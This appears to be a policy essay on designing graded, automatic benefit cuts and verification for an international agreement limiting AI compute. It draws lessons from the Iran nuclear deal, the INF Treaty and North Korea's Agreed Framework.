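Article 60 leaves room for a treaty's own rules about breach, so drafters can avoid most of these problems. If the treaty itself reduces the benefits as the account grows, a provider that cuts them is complying with the treaty. It doesn't have to prove a material breach or defend the cut as a countermeasure, which would have to be proportionate and follow a formal demand.

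### From a flag to a cut

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects a breach notifies the other, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they used as a model, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country can receive at most 20 of these inspections a year.

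The council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China can block an inspection and therefore a finding of breach. A recipient with an ally on the council could remove chips for years.

An inducement regime can cut benefits automatically on a fixed date unless a panel votes to stop the cut. This puts the burden of persuading the panel on the recipient, not the provider. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar mechanism to restore sanctions. A delay of thirty days before the cut would be long enough for a recount at most sites.

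In the meantime, the parties need to stop the problem from growing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, making checks more intrusive, pausing some or all of the suspect's machines, and imposing partial penalties. They point out that investigations are a nuisance, which gives an honest recipient a reason to keep good records. A pause is expensive, so it makes sense only in an emergency.

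An easier step is to stop chips from leaving monitored sites once a possible violation is flagged. In the earlier calculation of the cap, a freeze starting that day would shorten the provider's response time from five months to three and raise the safe allowance from 1,000 chips to 3,000, which would also benefit honest recipients.

The inspectors should have to show that the records and the count disagree. The burden of proof should then pass to the recipient, because it has the delivery notes, the repair logs and access to the buildings. Scher and colleagues go further in their draft, presuming that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

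A burden like that is unfair to an honest recipient if the gap is only measurement error, since there is nothing to explain. The size of the cut should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable and that states can adjust their checks to reach the certainty they want. In the earlier example, the provider was 72% sure of cheating after four years of typical readings from a cheat. That is too little to justify revoking all the benefits but easily enough for a cut of a few per cent.

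When a state refuses an inspection, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or treating the refusal itself as a violation. The account could also quantify the refusal if inspectors counted every chip at a closed site as missing until they were let in. A recipient that kept them out of a military data centre with 3,000 chips would then know that all 3,000 would be counted as missing.

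Some of those recipients will have real secrets. Harack and colleagues propose sending disputed material to a neutral data centre that both sides have checked, where a human assessor could examine it and report only whether it complies. The assessor might agree not to work for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. That is a lot to ask over a few hundred chips, but reasonable if the agreement would otherwise end.

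Frequent small cuts invite frequent small disputes, which is probably the best argument for a single line. Over four years there could be sixteen disputes instead of one. For example, the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries pays in instalments, and its standard agreements let the governing committee reduce a country's funding by a set sum for every kilogram of ozone-depleting chemicals above its target. Even so, according to a report published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the committee had to set up special groups to discuss when to release instalments and how to use penalty clauses.

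With automatic cuts, the parties still argue, but over a known sum that has already moved, and the provider isn't tempted to overlook a breach to avoid a dispute. A minimum size for each cut also helps, because many disputes would never start if cuts below 1 accumulated until the next quarter.

A recipient that expects a large cut in benefits might prefer to leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast a non-signatory could build a frontier data centre. That is also long enough to finish a hundred-day training run. The escrow fund should therefore stay frozen until inspectors have closed any inquiry, and a recipient that leaves with chips unaccounted for should forfeit it.

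False alarms will happen, and the money should be easy to return. If each cut goes into the escrow fund, the provider gains nothing by raising the alarm, and the recipient gets the sum back with interest when the chips turn up or a later count corrects the error. Lost computing time is harder to make up for, because a research group can't go back and use the machines when it needed them. The provider could later offer more time than was lost and pay for the recount. Neither side should be able to close an entry permanently, because a shortfall that looked like a clerical error in the second year may look different in the fourth, when inspectors find the chips.

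## Checking the design against past agreements

The full design, with a tolerance band, a cumulative account and graded cuts, is untested. The closest evidence comes from older agreements in which one party is said to have advanced in steps. Three are well documented: the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the 1994 agreement in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and reactors. The useful questions about each are what the parties counted, how much excess they tolerated, whether anyone kept a running total, and what happened to the benefits after each step.

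### Small excesses in Iran

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, and most of that relief came on a single day in January 2016. The deal, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), required Iran to keep its stock of enriched uranium under 300 kilograms for 15 years, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The deal also limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium.

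The caps on uranium and heavy water applied to stocks, so they worked as running totals. A kilogram that Iran made in the first year still counted in the third unless Iran had exported or diluted it. A cap on chips outside monitored sites also works as a running total, but a cap on FLOP per training run does not.

The heavy-water cap was the looser of the two because Iran had to offer any surplus for export, but the text only estimated its needs, at 130 tonnes. On 17 February 2016, IAEA inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, according to their first report, reproduced on the United States Institute of Peace's website The Iran Primer. They had already sealed 20 tonnes for shipment abroad. In Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016), an unnamed US official said that Iran had hidden nothing and was well under the limit again.

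It happened again that autumn. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), one of a series of reports with the same title, records 130.0 tonnes on 25 October and 130.1 tonnes on 8 November. Between those dates, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised his concern with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran then shipped out 11 tonnes, which the IAEA had verified at their destination by 6 December, and nobody withdrew any benefits. According to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016), Amano told the agency's board that Iran should avoid such situations "in order to maintain international confidence".

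That was a reasonable way to treat excesses of 0.7% and 0.08%. Iran's plant could make 16 tonnes a year, so the second excess amounted to about two days' production, and Iran removed more than a hundred times that amount. But Iran lost nothing by going over the limit, since the deal let it sell the surplus at international prices, and the first excess didn't affect how the parties treated the second. If they had lowered the cap by the amount of the first excess, as the EU does with fishing quotas, Iran would have been one tonne over in November instead of a tenth of a tonne. A rule like that would have made repeated small excesses visible without a confrontation.

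Critics complained about the leniency from the start. *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), from the Washington think tank FDD, cited a footnote in the first report showing that inspectors had yet to verify the quantity shipped out. A more troubling complaint was about what the parties counted. The parties interpreted the deal in private through the JCPOA Joint Commission. The commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) allowed Iran to hold surplus heavy water abroad until it found a buyer. Its *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) left enriched uranium stuck in a powder plant's equipment out of the count, provided that Iran flushed the equipment and, for 15 years, built nothing that could recover the material.

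*JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) reported that the commission had also exempted uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste. One unnamed official said that Iran would otherwise have exceeded the 300-kilogram cap on the day the deal took effect. Uranium in sludge is harder to use than uranium in a gas cylinder, so the exemption may have been sensible. But outsiders could not judge it, because the commission's decisions stayed private until the IAEA released eight of them in December 2016, according to The Washington Institute.

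A commission under an AI agreement would get similar requests about chips that have failed or gone into storage. In the running example, writing off 625 dead chips a quarter without checking the recipient's claim would bring every balance to zero and hide the whole diversion. The commission should therefore write off a chip only after inspectors have seen it destroyed, and it should publish each decision.

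### Iran's announced steps after 2019

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, and he restored American sanctions later that year. Iran went on observing its limits for another twelve months. On 8 May 2019 its president, Hassan Rouhani, said that Iran no longer felt bound by the uranium cap, and that it would exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. The steps that followed were these:

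| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Held 205.0 kg of enriched uranium; the 300 kg cap on gas equals 202.8 kg of uranium |
| 7 July 2019 | Began enriching above 3.67%, to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Began enriching with advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Enriched at Fordow, where the deal forbade it, and held 131.5 tonnes of heavy water |
| March 2020 | Held about 1,021 kg of enriched uranium |
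| September 2020 | Held 2,105 kg |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Stopped observing all its commitments, including extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |
| June 2025 | Held 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was at up to 60% |

The first and last quantities come from IAEA reports issued in July 2019 and September 2025. *Iran Boosts Enriched Uranium Stockpile* (Masterson, 2020) gives the March figure, and The Iran Primer lists most of the steps in between.

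The inspectors detected an excess of 2.2 kilograms, or 1.1%, on the day Iran announced it, so measurement was not the obstacle to restoring UN sanctions, which stayed off for another six years.

### Snapback

The deal's *snapback* mechanism gave each party a powerful way to restore those sanctions. A party that believed Iran was in breach could take its complaint to the Joint Commission, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board, and then back to the commission. This took at most 35 days unless the parties extended a stage. If the party was still dissatisfied and considered the breach "significant non-performance", it could then notify the UN Security Council.

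The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions came back. A permanent member can normally protect an ally from a penalty by vetoing it. Under snapback, a permanent member that wanted the penalty could veto the relief instead, and Iran's allies could not stop it. This is the arrangement recommended earlier for an inducement regime, in which a cut goes ahead unless a panel votes to stop it.

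The snapback procedure worked as its drafters intended. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it against Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and on 27 September six earlier UN resolutions came back into force.

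Snapback came very late, however. The three governments had opened the dispute process in January 2020 and then spent months trying to bring the United States back into the deal. According to their *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), Iran rejected two offers in 2022 and did not engage seriously with a third in July 2025. Their main firm step before snapback came in October 2023, when they kept some sanctions they had been due to lift. By the time they triggered snapback, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. Their right to use it was also due to expire in October 2025, which probably forced the decision.

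The size of the penalty helps to explain the delay. Snapback could be used only once, and it restored all the earlier UN sanctions together. No government was going to end the deal over 2.2 kilograms, and each later step was also small compared with what remained of the deal. The provider faces the same dilemma in the earlier calculation.

The delay also affects the cap, because the formula used earlier subtracts whatever a recipient could add before the provider responds. The deal's procedure took up to 65 days, close to the two months the running example allows for establishing what happened and acting. But six years and three months passed between the first breach and the return of UN sanctions. Drafters who use the length of the procedure in the formula will set the cap too high, unless the first penalties are small enough that a government will actually impose them.

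### Defection or a proportionate answer?

The three European governments describe creeping defection. They say Iran exceeded every limit it had accepted, its uranium stock reached 48 times the cap, and it had no credible civilian use for its highly enriched uranium. The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The Iran Primer describes the breaches as "incremental and calibrated" until November 2020, when assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. It also cites an estimate that the time Iran would need to make enough fuel for one bomb fell from a year in 2015 to about three months in 2021.

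Iran argues that the provider broke the deal first. The deal's text supports this on one important point: it records Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran also announced its steps and let inspectors measure them. In January 2020 it declared its programme free of all operational restrictions, yet in March the IAEA reported no change as a result. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's March Reports on Iran's Nuclear Activities Raise Questions* interprets Iran's continued cooperation with monitoring as a sign that it wanted to press the remaining parties for relief. In 2025 Iran's foreign minister argued that the Europeans had in effect left the deal and lost the right to snapback, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*.

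Iran's reading is better for 2019 and 2020. A state that wants to keep an agreement's benefits while eroding its limits hides its steps or makes them ambiguous. Iran did neither, and the United States, whose sanctions mattered most, had already withdrawn its sanctions relief.

The argument that Iran's steps were proportionate is weaker from February 2021, when Iran stopped the extra inspections, because a state that means to reverse its steps in return for relief needs inspectors who can confirm the reversal. In June 2022 Iran also removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct what happened to centrifuge production. Iran also could not reverse what its engineers had learned from running advanced machines. Steps that began as a response to the provider's breach therefore gave Iran much of what the deal had denied it. The same could happen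 in an AI agreement without anyone planning it.

Drafters can prepare for this by specifying what a recipient may do if the provider stops paying. The escrow fund described earlier is one option. If the provider cuts benefits without a finding of breach, the third party pays the whole fund to the recipient, and in return inspections continue for a fixed period even if the rest of the agreement lapses. In the running example, a provider that left after three years would forfeit 64. A superpower might still leave, but the recipient would have less reason to retaliate, and the inspectors would have time to make a final count.

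### Two permitted tests and one forbidden missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having any ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so neither side could cheat by slightly exceeding a permitted number. But the treaty had exceptions, and the American government says that Russia combined two of them to develop a forbidden missile.

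The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement, explains how Russia tested a banned missile in two parts. The treaty allowed a party to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. It also allowed mobile launchers for missiles with a range under 500 kilometres. According to Coats, Russia first flew a new missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile under 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests covered what Russia needed to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

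On this account, the long-range tests were illegal from the start because Russia intended to base the missile on land. An outside observer could see the launcher and the distance flown but not the intention. Coats added that Russia tested permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and he thought Russia regarded those tests as cover.

Russia has always denied this. According to Coats, it also asked how the United States knew and made accusations of its own. Once the Americans published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal. Its foreign ministry said it would keep to the treaty and objected to ultimatums, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia's counter-charges, listed in The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), were that American armed drones, target missiles and missile-defence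 launchers broke the treaty. Coats's statement is the accuser's version and contains no flight data that readers could use to check it. Its most telling detail is that Russia would not answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests, even after the Americans had given it details of the flights.

Nobody kept a record that linked one kind of test to the other, and because each side's benefit from the treaty was the other's restraint, neither had a benefit it could cut in part. The United States began complaining in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 without making progress, according to the Congressional Research Service, and again in December 2017. By late 2018, according to the United States, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Coats believed that Russia had wanted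 to keep the United States constrained while it built the missiles, which is what a recipient gains from incremental defection.

An AI agreement with exceptions is vulnerable to the same method. Suppose it allows training runs below a threshold and any amount of inference on existing models. A recipient could train a model just below the threshold at one site, then have it attempt millions of tasks at a second site and log the work as inference. It could use the scored attempts to improve the model in another run below the threshold. Each entry in the register would look legal, but the resulting model could be well beyond what the threshold was meant to permit.

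A better rule would count all compute spent on a model and its descendants towards one total, instead of counting each job separately. The missile treaty could have had a similar rule, banning any missile that had flown more than 500 kilometres from any launcher on land from ever flying from a mobile one. Intention would then have been irrelevant. Inspectors would still have had to show that the two tests used the same missile, which is what Russia disputed. Showing that two sets of model weights share an ancestor may be harder, because training changes the weights and the recipient controls the files.

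### North Korea's second route

Of the three cases, the Agreed Framework of October 1994 is closest to an inducement regime. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon under IAEA inspection. In return, an international consortium called KEDO would build it two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were ready. The cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

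On paper, this package had several features an AI provider would want. The oil came in instalments that the provider could stop, and the far more valuable reactors came at the end. Inspectors had a simple check to make, whether the frozen reactors were running, so they needed neither a tolerance band nor a running total.

The inspectors monitored only one of the two routes to a bomb. The other, enriching uranium, needs no reactor and can be done in an ordinary-looking building. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea first denied having said so, then confirmed the programme when confronted with new evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Oil deliveries had continued despite earlier American suspicions of secret nuclear work, and North Korea was in compliance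 on the route the inspectors monitored.

American officials argued that enrichment broke both the letter and the spirit of the accord, because North Korea had also promised to "consistently take steps" towards a peninsula without nuclear weapons, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. A broad promise like this lets a provider call the second route a breach after discovering it, but gives inspectors nothing to measure before then.

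The provider then used the one benefit it could stop quickly. Kerr (2002) reports in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* that on 14 November 2002 KEDO suspended the oil from the December shipment onwards, pending concrete and credible action by North Korea on the enrichment programme. The Congressional Research Service noted that North Korea stopped foreign monitors from checking how it used the oil. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and on 31 December the IAEA's inspectors left. According to the Associated Press, North Korea blamed the Americans, saying they had "unilaterally" given up their last commitment under the framework. But North Korea had begun the enrichment work before the oil stopped, so the cut cannot explain that work.

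All inspection ended 47 days after the first cut in benefits. The provider had punished a breach on the uncounted route by cutting the payment for the counted one, and so it lost the freeze as well. North Korea used the plutonium from Yongbyon in its first nuclear test in 2006. It is impossible to know whether a smaller response would have saved the freeze. George W. Bush's government thought North Korea had cheated throughout, and continuing to send fuel to a country that had just admitted to a secret weapons programme would have been very hard to defend in Washington.

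Still, drafters could make the smaller response available by tying separate benefits to each promise. In an AI agreement, some benefits could depend on the chip count and others on limits to research. If the provider found a secret research programme, it could stop the research benefits and continue the others, so the recipient would still have a reason to let inspectors count its chips. The research benefits should be modest, because the provider has so little chance of detecting whether the recipient is complying with the research limits.

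### How far the cases carry over

Three cases can show how a weakness works but not how common it is. These three are well known because one side publicly accused another of cheating and the agreements then collapsed. Agreements that quietly held attract less attention, and a party that defected in small steps without being caught would not appear on any list. Accusations of cheating on the nuclear test ban rested largely on a faulty correction for geology, so a provider that learned only from Iran and North Korea might become too quick to see a pattern in its own measurement errors.

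The causes are also hard to separate. In both the Iranian and North Korean cases, the United States cut the benefits under a different government from the one that had signed the agreement. Bush distrusted a bargain that Bill Clinton had made, and Trump had campaigned against Barack Obama's. The change of government may explain how these agreements ended as much as any flaw in their thresholds does. This matters for AI because an agreement of four years or more would probably outlast at least one of the governments that signed it.

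None of the three agreements kept a cumulative account of violations and reduced benefits gradually in response, so they can't show whether doing so would have helped. Graded cuts might have given the Europeans an option besides talks in 2019. But Iran acted as it did because it had lost American trade, and a European cut of a few per cent might have changed nothing or hastened the end of the inspections.

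The pace of the Iran case is the part least applicable to AI. In the time between Iran's first breach and the return of UN sanctions, the danger line for compute would fall about thirteenfold if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, and more than 900-fold if they improved threefold a year. Over roughly the same period, Iran increased its uranium stock about 48-fold, using thousands of centrifuges in plants that inspectors knew about.
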